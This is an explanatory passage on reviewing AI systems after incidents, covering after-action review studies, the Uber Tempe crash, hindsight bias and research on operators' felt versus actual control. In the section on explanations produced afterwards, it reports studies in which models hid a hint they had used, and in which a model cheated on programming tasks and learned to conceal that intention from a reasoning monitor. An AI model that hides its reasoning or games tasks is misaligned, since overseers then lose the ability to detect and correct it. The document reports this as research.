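Once the two aircraft have passed, the air traffic controller has time to read the 150-word explanation that would have been too long to read during the conflict. She can also replay the radar picture and check what the assistant told her about the third aircraft. What she learns may help her handle the next conflict.

If the replay shows that the third aircraft had already levelled off when the assistant predicted that it would keep climbing, the controller gains retrospective understanding of one bad recommendation. If engineers then confirm that the assistant always predicts that a climbing aircraft will keep climbing, she also gains general understanding, because she has learned a rule about the assistant's limits. An instructor can turn the event into a practice case for colleagues who were not on shift. The next time the assistant's advice depends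 on a climbing aircraft, any of them can check how high that aircraft is cleared to climb. If nobody confirms the rule or passes it on, the controller has only an account of one event.

### The steps of an after-action review

The best-known procedure is the after-action review, a structured discussion of what people expected, what happened, why, and what to do differently. The US Army devised it in the 1970s, drawing partly on the experience of its Second World War historians, who had interviewed soldiers straight after battle. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, senior leaders had previously reviewed exercises by lecturing the soldiers, usually in a negative tone, which seemed to make units perform worse. In an after-action review, the leader asks open questions and the soldiers work out the answers.

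*Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a systematic review of methods that hospitals could borrow from fields such as aviation and firefighting, gives four main questions. In the controller's case, the discussion might go like this:

1. What was supposed to happen? The controller says she expected the assistant to warn her in time and to predict the paths of all nearby aircraft correctly.
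2. What actually happened? The group replays the radar and puts the assistant's messages, the radio calls and the controller's actions in order, with times.
3. Why did the two differ? The assistant projected the third aircraft's climb forward and took no account of the altitude at which it had to stop.
4. What can people learn from it? Engineers will find out whether the assistant ever receives that altitude. Until they report back, controllers will check it themselves.

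Reviewers can easily rush the first question, but the answer reveals the operator's mental model. If the assistant did what its designers intended and still surprised the controller, she needs better training or a better display. If it did something they had not intended, engineers need to repair it. A group that starts with the third question may settle on a cause before establishing the facts, and then remember mainly the facts that fit.

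### Adapting the review to judge an AI system

Soldiers use after-action reviews to examine their own conduct. Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the method into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), which one person can use to judge an AI system's decisions and work out when to rely on it.

*Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version of the review. A facilitator explains the task and the AI agent's goal. For each decision under review, the assessor says what she thinks should happen, watches what does happen, and suggests why. She then reads the agent's explanation and says whether she would let the agent make such decisions for her, and what she would change. After the last decision, she sums up what she has learned.

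Mai and colleagues tried this with 11 students who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI class. The students watched an agent play a simplified version of StarCraft II and reviewed about every third decision. The explanation was a diagram of the agent's best options, its opponent's likely replies and the predicted results. Many students said the questions kept their thinking organised, and only one found them unhelpful. But several became convinced that the agent was following a long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead and the diagram showed no such plan.

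*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) added a second study that compared two explanations of the same agent. One gave only a score for each possible move, and the other also showed the future positions the agent predicted. With the fuller explanation, participants could check these predictions against what they knew of the game and show that some were wrong. A reviewer can't make the same check with only a score, such as 0.6 for a move.

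Neither study had a comparison group without the review, so neither could show how much it helped. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) included such a group in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI, and assigned each to a group by flipping a coin. Everyone watched an agent lose a game, saw the same explanations of two of its decisions, and looked for errors in its reasoning. One group also answered the AAR/AI questions, finished each part of the explanation before moving on, and could label the problems they found.

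The explanations contained ten known bugs. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would gain two units of a certain type from a building that could produce only one. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% after one move and 0.1% after an almost identical move.

| | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
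| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a bug | 18% | 12% |

The AAR/AI group found more of the bugs, and a larger share of its reports was correct, even though people who report more problems usually raise more false alarms. Khanna and colleagues describe participants in that group as almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but this figure is a ratio of odds, which overstates the difference in likelihood. If 30% of one group and 7% of another found a bug, the odds ratio would be about 5.7, but the first group would be only 4.3 times as likely to find it. On average, the AAR/AI group found about three times as many bugs as the other group.

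The AAR/AI group also spent longer on the task, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The experiment did not test the questions, the labels and the fixed order of work separately, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Participants whose labels referred to the game, to AI or to arithmetic tended to find more bugs, perhaps because such labels made them look for a general problem behind each case. But participants who understood the agent better may also have written better labels for that reason.

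Even with the method, participants missed about three-quarters of the bugs, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them easier to see. Participants also knew beforehand that the agent would lose, whereas hospital staff reviewing an ordinary week would not know whether there was anything to find. The experiment supports AAR/AI as a way of finding faults, but Khanna and colleagues did not test whether participants later made better decisions about when to rely on the agent. A real system may also produce far more decisions than anyone could examine this way. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues developed visual tools for applying the method to agents in more complex environments.

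### What studies of team debriefs measured

There is much more evidence for reviewing human performance. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples covering 2,136 people or teams. Those who held debriefs, another name for after-action reviews, performed an average of 0.67 standard deviations better than those who did not. Without three unusually large results, the difference was 0.54. The average debrief took about 18 minutes.

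Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the main result as an improvement of about 25%, which matches a change in rank rather than a 25% higher score. If scores follow the usual bell curve, someone 0.67 standard deviations above the comparison group's average does better than about 75% of that group, while an average member does better than 50%. Excluding the three large results lowers the 75% to about 71%.

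Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Team debriefs seemed especially effective when researchers measured the whole team's performance, but the effect of 1.20 standard deviations fell to 0.55 without two unusually large results. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulated tasks, and the six from real work had a slightly smaller average effect. Many studies did not assign people to groups at random.

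According to Muñoz (2022), a later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur covered 61 studies and found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations. This agrees reasonably well with the earlier result, though the later analysis probably includes many of the same studies. There is less evidence from large emergencies. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* says its authors knew of no systematic research on whether such reviews improve preparedness for public health emergencies.

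The studies measured how well people did a task after discussing their own actions, so they don't establish that a debrief helps people understand an AI system. A surgical team might improve because its members learned to speak up sooner, which would not help them notice that a program misreads scans from an old scanner. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser) covers 91 studies, in which technology appears mostly as an aid to the exercise or the discussion, such as a simulator. People can also change their behaviour because of what they said in a debrief, but an AI system will keep making the same error unless somebody changes the software or the way people use it.

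### What a record has to contain

Video and similar aids made little difference in the studies that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined, perhaps because participants could remember most of what they had done. But nobody remembers what a program calculated, so a review of an AI system depends on records that the system or the equipment around it made at the time.

| What to record | Question it answers | Risk if it is missing |
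|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including late and missing ones | What information did the system have? | Reviewers cannot tell bad data from a bad model |
| Outputs, including any it changed or withdrew | What did it recommend or do, and when? | They see only the last recommendation |
| Confidence and predictions | Did it give any sign of doubt, and what did it expect? | They cannot check its predictions against events |
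| Model version and settings | Which system was running? | They may test a newer version that no longer makes the error |
| Displays and sounds | What could the operator have known? | They may assume that she saw everything in the log |
| The operator's actions | Did she accept, change or reject the output? | They cannot separate the system's error from her response |

The clocks used for all these records have to be synchronized. If the recommendation log's clock runs two seconds behind the operator console's, an operator who acted before a warning may appear to have ignored it.

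Engineers can rerun the decision if they have the inputs and the exact version of the system. They can then change one input at a time, such as the third aircraft's altitude limit, to find out what the output depended on. For a language model, they also need the full text it received, any documents it looked up, and the settings that control random variation in its answers. Without these, the same question may produce a different answer on the second run.

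Operators and investigators need different things from this material. EASA covers explanations during operation under human factors, but explanations after operations in its chapter on assurance, which concerns how engineers show that a system is sound. A complete log may satisfy an engineer and any legal requirement but still mean little to a controller. Somebody has to turn it into the radar picture she remembers and add the missing information.

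### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with an automated driving system developed by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB, which had also investigated the Royal Majesty, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in detail and published its findings in 2019.

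| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object, which was the woman |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and predicted no collision |
| 1.5 | Predicted that she would be partly in the vehicle's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Predicted that she would be fully in its path, and began a one-second delay before acting |
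| 0.2 | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

The system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It could therefore treat her as a series of new objects, some of them stationary, even though she was walking steadily. Its developers had not accounted for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing. They had added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise make the vehicle brake hard. The vehicle travelled nearly 20 metres during the delay.

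At the time, the operator had no way of knowing that the system had detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, that it kept changing its classification, or that it was delaying its response. The first alert came far too late for a person to act on. Even if she had understood the system's general design perfectly, she could not have worked out what it was calculating about this woman.

However, the operator could have seen the woman. Video from inside the vehicle showed that the operator looked down repeatedly during the trip and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. She told investigators that she had been watching the system's screen, but the NTSB concluded that her mobile phone had distracted her. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The records therefore supported two findings that people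 might otherwise have treated as competing explanations: the system had a serious fault, and an attentive operator could probably have compensated for it.

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency contributed. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's system was driving. Several months earlier, it had also stopped putting a second person in the vehicle.

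Uber later reused the sensor data from the crash to test a newer version of its software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the new version would have handled that scene differently, but much weaker evidence that it would respond safely to a person in a wheelchair or at a crossing in heavy rain.

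### Hindsight and blame

Anyone who reads that timeline knows how it ends, so the right action at every point seems obvious. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. People also tend to judge a decision by its result. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in descriptions of real cases. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary, and others read the same description with a permanent injury. The share of ratings that judged the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

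*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argues that hindsight leads reviewers to focus on what an operator did wrong rather than what made sense to her in the circumstances. One remedy is to show some reviewers only the displays and messages she had, ask what they would do next, and then show them the outcome and the full log. If most of them choose as she did, replacing her will not prevent a similar accident.

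The first account of an accident can also present a permanent limit of the system as a momentary lapse. In May 2016 a Tesla using its Autopilot feature hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. As Dobbe recounts, Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. The NTSB later found that the system had not been built to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so. A driver who believed Tesla's account might take extra care in bright sunshine, but the NTSB's finding means he needs to watch for crossing traffic in any light.

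People who expect punishment become defensive and share less in a review. For this reason, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count a discussion as a debrief only if its main purpose is to learn. In a survey of US firefighters reported in *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, one participant said that after-action reviews allowed them "to say something without retribution". *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance for hospital teams from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, advises leaders to avoid blaming individuals.

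Detailed records make it harder to promise staff that a review won't be used to punish them, since a log that shows why a doctor accepted bad advice can also support a disciplinary case against her. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Some fields separate learning from enforcement. Pilots in the United States, for example, can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. Such schemes can't protect everyone in every case, and few people would want them to cover deliberate recklessness. But if staff think that every report will count against them, they will mostly report only the events they can't hide.

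### Explanations produced afterwards

A heat map or list of factors that engineers produce a month after an event is a new calculation that only approximates how the model reached its recommendation. If the developer has updated the model since, it may also describe the wrong version. Running the saved inputs through the saved version gives stronger evidence. If the recommendation changes when engineers correct one altitude and nothing else, that altitude made a difference, even if the heat map didn't highlight it.

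The problem is more obvious with a language model. When someone asks a chatbot why it recommended a drug yesterday, the chatbot generates new text. Its input may include the earlier conversation, but it has no stored record of the calculation that produced the recommendation.

Reasoning that a model wrote before it answered is a better record because it existed at the time. It may still be incomplete, as in Anthropic's 2025 tests, where models used a hint without mentioning it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reported that a second model caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's written reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When the researchers then trained the first model to avoid writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intention and often went on cheating.

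A reviewer can use a system's written reasoning to decide what to check. If the reasoning mentions an old laboratory result, she can find out whether the system received that result and whether a newer one changes the recommendation. She learns much less if the reasoning mentions nothing suspicious. She also needs to know whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, since that could make the absence of anything suspicious even less informative.

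### Patterns and missing cases

People who review only failures can find a pattern where there is none. Suppose a sepsis program raises 100 alerts on a ward, 80 for patients who have had surgery and 20 for others. Ten of the alerts are wrong, eight of them for surgical patients. A team that reads only those ten will notice that 80% involved surgery and may warn staff to distrust alerts for surgical patients. But the error rate was 10% in both groups (8 of 80 and 2 of 20), which the team could have discovered by reviewing the correct alerts too.

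A single dramatic event can easily mislead reviewers because they have nothing to compare it with. They can test their explanation by searching the records for similar cases. For example, if the assistant went wrong because a climbing aircraft levelled off, it should have made worse predictions for other aircraft that levelled off than for aircraft that kept climbing. If it didn't, the reviewers have probably found the wrong cause or only part of it.

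Most errors are never reviewed. Suppose a hospital's program makes 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 100 are wrong. Doctors catch 90 of the errors and accept 10, one of which injures a patient. If the hospital investigates only injuries, it will study one error in 100, although it could learn just as much about the program's limits from the other 99. It can find the 90 that doctors caught fairly easily if the program records when doctors reject its advice, though some rejections will be doctors' mistakes.

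The nine errors that doctors accepted without harm are harder to find. If doctors accept every correct recommendation, they accept 9,910 recommendations in the year, including the ten errors, and a random sample of 500 of these has only about a 40% chance of including any of the errors. The hospital would do better to search for accepted recommendations contradicted by later evidence, such as a laboratory test that ruled out sepsis. That search will still miss errors for which nobody ordered a test.

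Recordings are useful only if someone reviews them. Uber's test vehicles had cameras pointing at their operators, and managers could have watched the footage after any trip, but the NTSB found that they rarely did. If they had reviewed uneventful trips, they might have seen operators looking away from the road and been able to intervene before a crash.

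## The sense of control, and how training, explanation and review change it

An air traffic controller who has reviewed a bad recommendation may know exactly why her AI assistant made it. On her next shift, she may feel more in control of the assistant because she knows what to look for, or less in control because she has seen how easily it misled her. Either way, her sense of control doesn't show whether she could stop the next mistake in time.

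An operator's sense of control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is her feeling that she causes and steers what happens. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, a 2021 paper by Ueda and colleagues, researchers have proposed that losing this sense is one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people struggle to take over when automation fails. An operator who doesn't feel that she is causing anything may stop following events closely. But the causation could also run the other way, since an operator who has stopped following events has good reason to feel less in control.

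### Felt control, actual control and responsibility

A person can feel in control without having actual control, the ability to change the outcome in the time available. For example, someone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing may think she has stopped the traffic when the lights were on a timer. Conversely, the attendant on a driverless train may feel like a passenger after hours of watching, although she could stop the train at any moment with the emergency brake.

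Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) found that research papers sometimes use "agency" to mean the experience that our actions are responsible for outcomes, and sometimes to mean the material influence we have on a situation. A claim that a new display increases operators' agency may therefore mean that they can do more, or only that they feel they can.

*Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) lists four things that affect how much control a person has. Suppose an AI system adjusts the rate at which a pump gives a patient a drug. The nurse needs a relevant action, such as pressing a stop button, and that action has to work. She also needs to predict what pressing the button will do, and to tell afterwards whether her action or something else caused a change in the patient. Explanation and review mainly help her predict effects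 and trace causes. Training can also teach her to use the button quickly, but none of the three helps if the pump has no stop button.

Responsibility is a separate matter, because it concerns who should answer for the outcome. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons, requires that people understand the system, can intervene effectively, and can trace responsibility for what it does. A hospital could meet the last requirement on paper by naming the nurse as responsible for the pump, without giving her any way to stop it.

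*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on agency and AI, describes an experiment in which people felt less control over an action when someone ordered them to do it. The people who gave the orders also felt less control than when they acted themselves. If AI advice has the same effect as an order, an operator who follows it may feel that the decision was hardly hers, even if her employer holds her fully responsible. This is an inference, and it may not hold because operators can usually refuse advice.

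### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to measure people's sense of control is to ask them to rate how much they agree with a statement such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". People may partly reconstruct the feeling when they answer. *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* describes theories in which people infer their control after the event, and notes that outside cues can create an illusory sense of it. People who can see that an experiment is about automation may also just report how much of the work they did.

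The main indirect measure of the sense of control is based on how people perceive time. When people deliberately do something that has an effect a moment later, the two events usually seem closer together than they were. Patrick Haggard, the neuroscientist who identified this effect, called it intentional binding. Coyle (2013), in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, summarises an experiment in which people heard a beep 250 milliseconds after pressing a key or tapping their own arm. On average, the interval felt like 207 milliseconds after a key press and 141 milliseconds after an arm tap. Coyle treats a shorter felt interval as a sign of a stronger sense of control, and concludes that people feel more in control when they use their skin as the button.

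Researchers obtain such figures in two ways. In the more precise method, people watch a clock hand that goes round about every two and a half seconds, and report where it was when they acted or when they heard the sound. The experimenter compares these reports with reports from trials that had only the action or only the sound. Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, note that this method regularly takes more than 20 minutes for each condition and demands close attention to the clock. That makes it poorly suited to pilots, who have to watch their instruments. Experiments on automation therefore tend to ask people to estimate the interval between the action and the sound directly, which is easier but less robust.

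Binding is attractive as a measure because people can't easily adjust their time estimates to please an experimenter, but researchers disagree about what it measures. In Coyle's experiment, the key and the tap both always produced the beep, so people had the same actual control with each. More troubling, Bergström and colleagues report that two research groups found binding for actions that people only observed. They also report that Dewey and Knoblich, and separately Saito and colleagues, found no correlation between binding and people's own ratings of their control.

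Binding may reflect a belief that one event caused another, whoever or whatever acted. Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, found that it also occurred when a machine pressed the key, though it was stronger when people pressed it themselves. People also tend to underestimate an interval when something else occupies their attention, so a demanding task could produce what looks like strong binding even if their sense of control hasn't changed.

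Ratings of control are also an imperfect measure, because success can influence them. Bergström and colleagues had people play a simple game by tapping their skin, a touchpad or a button. In an earlier experiment, binding had been strongest with skin. As that result would suggest, people rated their control higher with skin than with the touchpad. But they did not rate it higher with skin than with the button, where they performed best. They may have felt in control of the button partly because they were doing well.

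### Handing over more of the work

Many later studies build on an experiment reported in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012). Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, the system circled it in red, and the first aircraft needed a new heading. The level of automation determined how much of this work the person had to do.

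| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Dials it in | Presses the button to start the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | System | Person | Person |
| Third | System | System | Person |
| Full | System | System | System |

A message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect. Participants estimated this delay. After nine trials at each level of automation, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell. Excluding variation attributed to other factors, the level of automation accounted for 69% of the variation in the time estimates and 79% in the ratings.

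At the first three levels, participants pressed the same button just before the delay, yet the delay seemed longer to them if the system had chosen the heading or dialled it in. Berberian and colleagues concluded that the sense of control comes partly from choosing and preparing an action, and not only from seeing the expected result. An operator who approves a machine's decisions may therefore feel less in control than one who makes the decisions, even though both give the final command. Full automation is harder to compare with the other levels because participants did not press a button themselves, so they could not time the delay from their own action.

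Automation made no significant difference to the estimates when the delay was 0.75 seconds. Berberian and colleagues suggested that binding occurs only within a certain range of delays, which depends on the task. They also reported an average correlation of −0.84 between each person's time estimates and ratings, and took this as support for using binding as a measure. But each person contributed only four pairs of values, one for each level of automation. With so few pairs, any two things that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly, including the delay estimates and the number of jobs the person had to do.

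A small amount of help from a computer may not reduce people's sense of control. Coyle summarises a second experiment, first published with colleagues in 2012, in which 24 people used a mouse to hit targets while the computer drew the pointer towards the nearest one. Each hit caused a beep after a varying delay, and participants estimated the delay. Binding was weaker with medium help than with mild help, but did not differ significantly between no help and mild help, or between medium and strong help. Coyle suggested that there may be a tipping point below which help causes no noticeable loss of felt control. The overall difference between the four levels of help was only just significant, and Coyle called for the experiment to be repeated.

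Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used a real robot arm and relied on ratings alone. Twenty-four people guided the arm towards a small can with a joystick. The arm's direction was a weighted mixture of two commands:

direction = *α* × robot's command + (1 − *α*) × person's command

When *α* was 0, the person steered the arm alone. When it was 1, the robot chose the direction, but the arm moved only while the person used the joystick. People rated their control lower as *α* rose, and the statistical tests suggested that most of the drop came in the middle of *α*'s range.

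Geometry may explain part of this pattern. Suppose the person pushes the joystick left while the robot's command is straight ahead at the same speed. The arm then moves 18 degrees away from her chosen direction when *α* is 0.25, 45 degrees when it is 0.5, 72 degrees when it is 0.75 and 90 degrees when it is 1. The angle changes fastest as *α* rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Collier and colleagues found that larger angles went with lower ratings, and proposed that a robot could monitor the angle to estimate how its user feels.

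More assistance from the robot shortened the arm's path and lowered the person's ratings of her control. Across 120 attempts, longer paths went with higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.52. The effect of assistance could produce this correlation by itself, so it does not show that feeling in control makes people steer badly. In some attempts with a lot of assistance, the arm took a nearly ideal path and the person still rated her control above neutral.

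Participants later set *α* themselves with a dial. Their average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of 192 attempts, near 1 in 20%, and 0 in only 5%. But the dial started at 0.5, which may have influenced their choice. In two-thirds of attempts, they did not adjust the assistance partway through, perhaps because they were busy with the joystick.

Some kinds of help strengthen the sense of control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes a pointing task in which a computer carried out people's correct commands and ignored the wrong ones. People felt more in control than when the computer carried out every command, although they had less influence over the movement. The paper also describes the main finding of Ueda's team, that the sense of control rose with low to medium automation and fell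 once automation passed 90%, although performance kept improving. People seem to take credit for good results as long as they can plausibly see them as their own.

### Announcing actions and showing confidence

According to one theory of the sense of control, people compare what happens with what they expected, and feel in control when the two match. A system that announces its next action gives the operator an accurate expectation. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested such messages in two experiments on supervising aircraft (*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, 2018). With the messages, people accepted the system more and performed better. Vantrepotte and colleagues, whose team included one of the same researchers, report that the messages also increased the sense of control.

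If the theory is right, an announcement could have this effect even when the operator can do nothing about the announced action. A passenger who hears that her train is about to brake isn't surprised when it does, but she can't prevent it. An announcement increases an operator's actual control only if it leaves her time to object and the system can accept her objection.

*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), an earlier paper by Vantrepotte's team, tested the effect of showing people a system's confidence. People had to avoid an obstacle, and in some trials they were not free to choose the direction. When the system showed its confidence, people had a stronger sense of control, were more confident in the decision and performed better. They also had a stronger sense of control when the system made the decision for them, which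 is the opposite of Berberian's result.

The 2023 experiment varied how reliable the system was. Thirty-four people judged which way a cloud of dots was heading and pressed a key to avoid it. They chose the key in half the trials and had to press the one the system had chosen in the other half. In half the trials, the system also showed how confident it was. A sound followed the key press, and people estimated the delay. The table shows how much they underestimated it.

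| Comparison | Average underestimate |
|---|---|
| Least, medium and most reliable system | 159, 146 and 127 milliseconds |
| Confidence shown: least and most reliable system | 184 and 121 milliseconds |
| Confidence hidden: system chose and person chose | 156 and 121 milliseconds |

If binding measures the sense of control, people felt most in control with the system that made the most mistakes. When its confidence was hidden, they also felt more in control pressing a key it had chosen for them than choosing freely. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the task when they know the system is unreliable, and that binding reflects this effort. If so, binding is a doubtful measure of whether operators feel in control. Showing the system's confidence had no significant overall effect on binding, but it changed how binding varied with the system's reliability and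 with who chose the key. Vantrepotte and colleagues nevertheless summarise the experiment as showing that an explained system increases the sense of control.

People's opinions of the system followed its reliability more sensibly. As it became more reliable, they rated its usefulness at 45, 55 and 67 out of 100, and their confidence that the choice was right rose from 5.4 to 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 8. When they chose freely, they were right 82% of the time if they could see the system's confidence and 79% if they could not, although the benefit was clear only for the most reliable system. These measures are more useful to a designer than the time estimates because a good result is easier to define. An operator should be more confident in a more reliable system and make fewer mistakes with its help.

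### Training and review

None of these experiments compared trained people with untrained ones. Collier and colleagues gave everyone practice with the arm, and Vantrepotte and colleagues gave everyone practice with the dots, so neither study can show how practice affected felt control. Training probably increases it, since a trained operator can predict the system better and carry out her own actions more reliably. The danger is that training may increase felt control more than actual control.

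In *Young Drivers' Overestimation of Their Own Skill*, Gregersen (1996) randomly divided 53 learner drivers between two half-hour lessons in braking and avoiding obstacles on a slippery surface. One lesson aimed to make them as skilled as possible, and the other to show them that their skill in an emergency was limited and unpredictable. A week later, the first group rated their skill higher than the second, but the two groups performed about equally well. A simulator course on taking over from an AI system might similarly lead trainees to overestimate their skill if instructors let every trainee finish with a run of successes.

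Instructors can compare felt and actual control. Suppose a trainee expects to recover from 18 of 20 simulated failures but recovers from only 11. If 5 of the 20 would have ended harmlessly without her, her actions prevented harm in 6. After more training, she expects to recover from 14 of 20 similar failures and does. Her felt control has fallen and her actual control has risen. An airline or hospital should want this result, but an instructor who only asked trainees how much in control they felt would have judged the course a failure.

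The closest evidence on review comes from people who checked an AI system's work afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read anonymised conversations between the course's 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. They were advanced students with a teaching job, not operators of dangerous equipment, and they read the conversations too late to intervene.

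The tutors felt free to decide how to do this work but doubted that it had any effect. One said they "don't know whether it helps". They also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed having treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as good in another.

After two months, Faas and colleagues changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, share them with colleagues, receive feedback on their comments and message students. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. In questionnaires, all but one of the tutors then reported a greater sense of mastery, which covers understanding the system and one's own role. Tutors still doubted their impact, and Faas and colleagues concluded that interface design could not remove this doubt while tutors had no regular way to see their comments change the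 assistant.

The tutors' doubt was also largely justified, because the researchers used their comments to change the assistant only once. The tutors had a good deal of control over their own work but very little over the system. Persuading them that their comments mattered would have made them feel better but misled them. A hospital that wants doctors to report an AI program's errors could give them a better reason to feel in control by acting on the reports. It could then show each doctor how the revised program handles the case she reported.

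Hindsight may also lead an operator to overestimate, during a review, how much control she had. Reviewers can check for this by marking on the event's timeline the first moment she could have known of the danger and the last moment her action would have worked. If her last chance to act came before she could have known, she had no actual control over the outcome, however obvious the right action seems later.

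### Does understanding give control?

People who design explanations often hope to give users more control. The reasoning is that an operator who gains an accurate understanding from an explanation knows what action would change the outcome. If that action is available, she takes it, and it works in time, the explanation has helped her control the outcome. Adenuga and Dodge are more cautious, and call explanation one of several possible first steps towards agency. They think it helps mainly by letting people act more effectively in future interactions.

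Each step in this reasoning can fail. Operators may misread an explanation, or feel that they understand one when they don't. Those who correctly see that advice is wrong may not know what to do instead, like a clinician who rejects a biased prediction but cannot make the diagnosis alone. The crew of the Ethiopian 737 MAX switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down, but could not turn the manual wheel at that speed, and a better understanding of the system would not have made it easier to turn.

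An operator also needs permission to act. A nurse may know that a pump is giving too much of a drug and have a stop button within reach, but hospital rules may require her to call a doctor first. If the doctor takes ten minutes to arrive and the patient will be harmed in five, the nurse has no more control than if the button were broken. An explanation on the pump's screen would tell her what was going wrong but would not let her stop it. The hospital could give her control by changing the rule.

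How much an operator needs to understand to have control depends on how safe the simplest action is. Where stopping is safe, an operator can have some control with very little understanding. A factory worker, for example, can stop a conveyor belt without knowing why it has jammed. But a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in the air, so she needs to understand enough to choose a better action.

An operator can feel in control even when some of these conditions are not met. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer described an experiment in which office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their own ticket and others were handed one. When the experimenter later asked how much they would sell it for, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others for $1.96. Choosing a ticket had no effect on the chance of winning, but it resembled choices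 that do affect results.

People are also more willing to use an algorithm when they have a small amount of real control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts of students' test results and an algorithm's imperfect ones. About half chose the algorithm when they could not change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast slightly, and it made little difference whether the limit was ten percentile points or two. This measured people's choices rather than their feelings, and using the algorithm was often a good choice because it forecast better than they did. But an adjustment of two points can't correct a forecast that is wrong by thirty. A doctor who can change an AI system's recommended dose by only 2% might accept the system more readily for the same reason, and still be unable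 to prevent a serious overdose.

A designer can make people feel in control without giving them any control. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people felt more control over an automated object when it responded to their actions in ways unrelated to the task. Adenuga and Dodge suggest that controls with no real effect might be acceptable where little is at stake, including in some training, as long as people also have real ones. Training for safety-critical work should not include such controls, because a trainee might learn to rely on an action that does nothing.

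The feeling of control may still have some value of its own, for instance by keeping operators attentive. Berberian and colleagues left the question of whether systems that give people a stronger sense of control also improve performance to future research. In the robot-arm experiment, the ratings and performance moved in opposite directions. Until there is better evidence, designers have more reason to increase operators' actual control and let the feeling follow than to aim for the feeling itself.

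### Blame without control

When an automated system causes harm, people often look first at the operator because she was the last person involved. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that an operator can take the moral and legal blame for a failure even if she had only limited control over what the system did, and that this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

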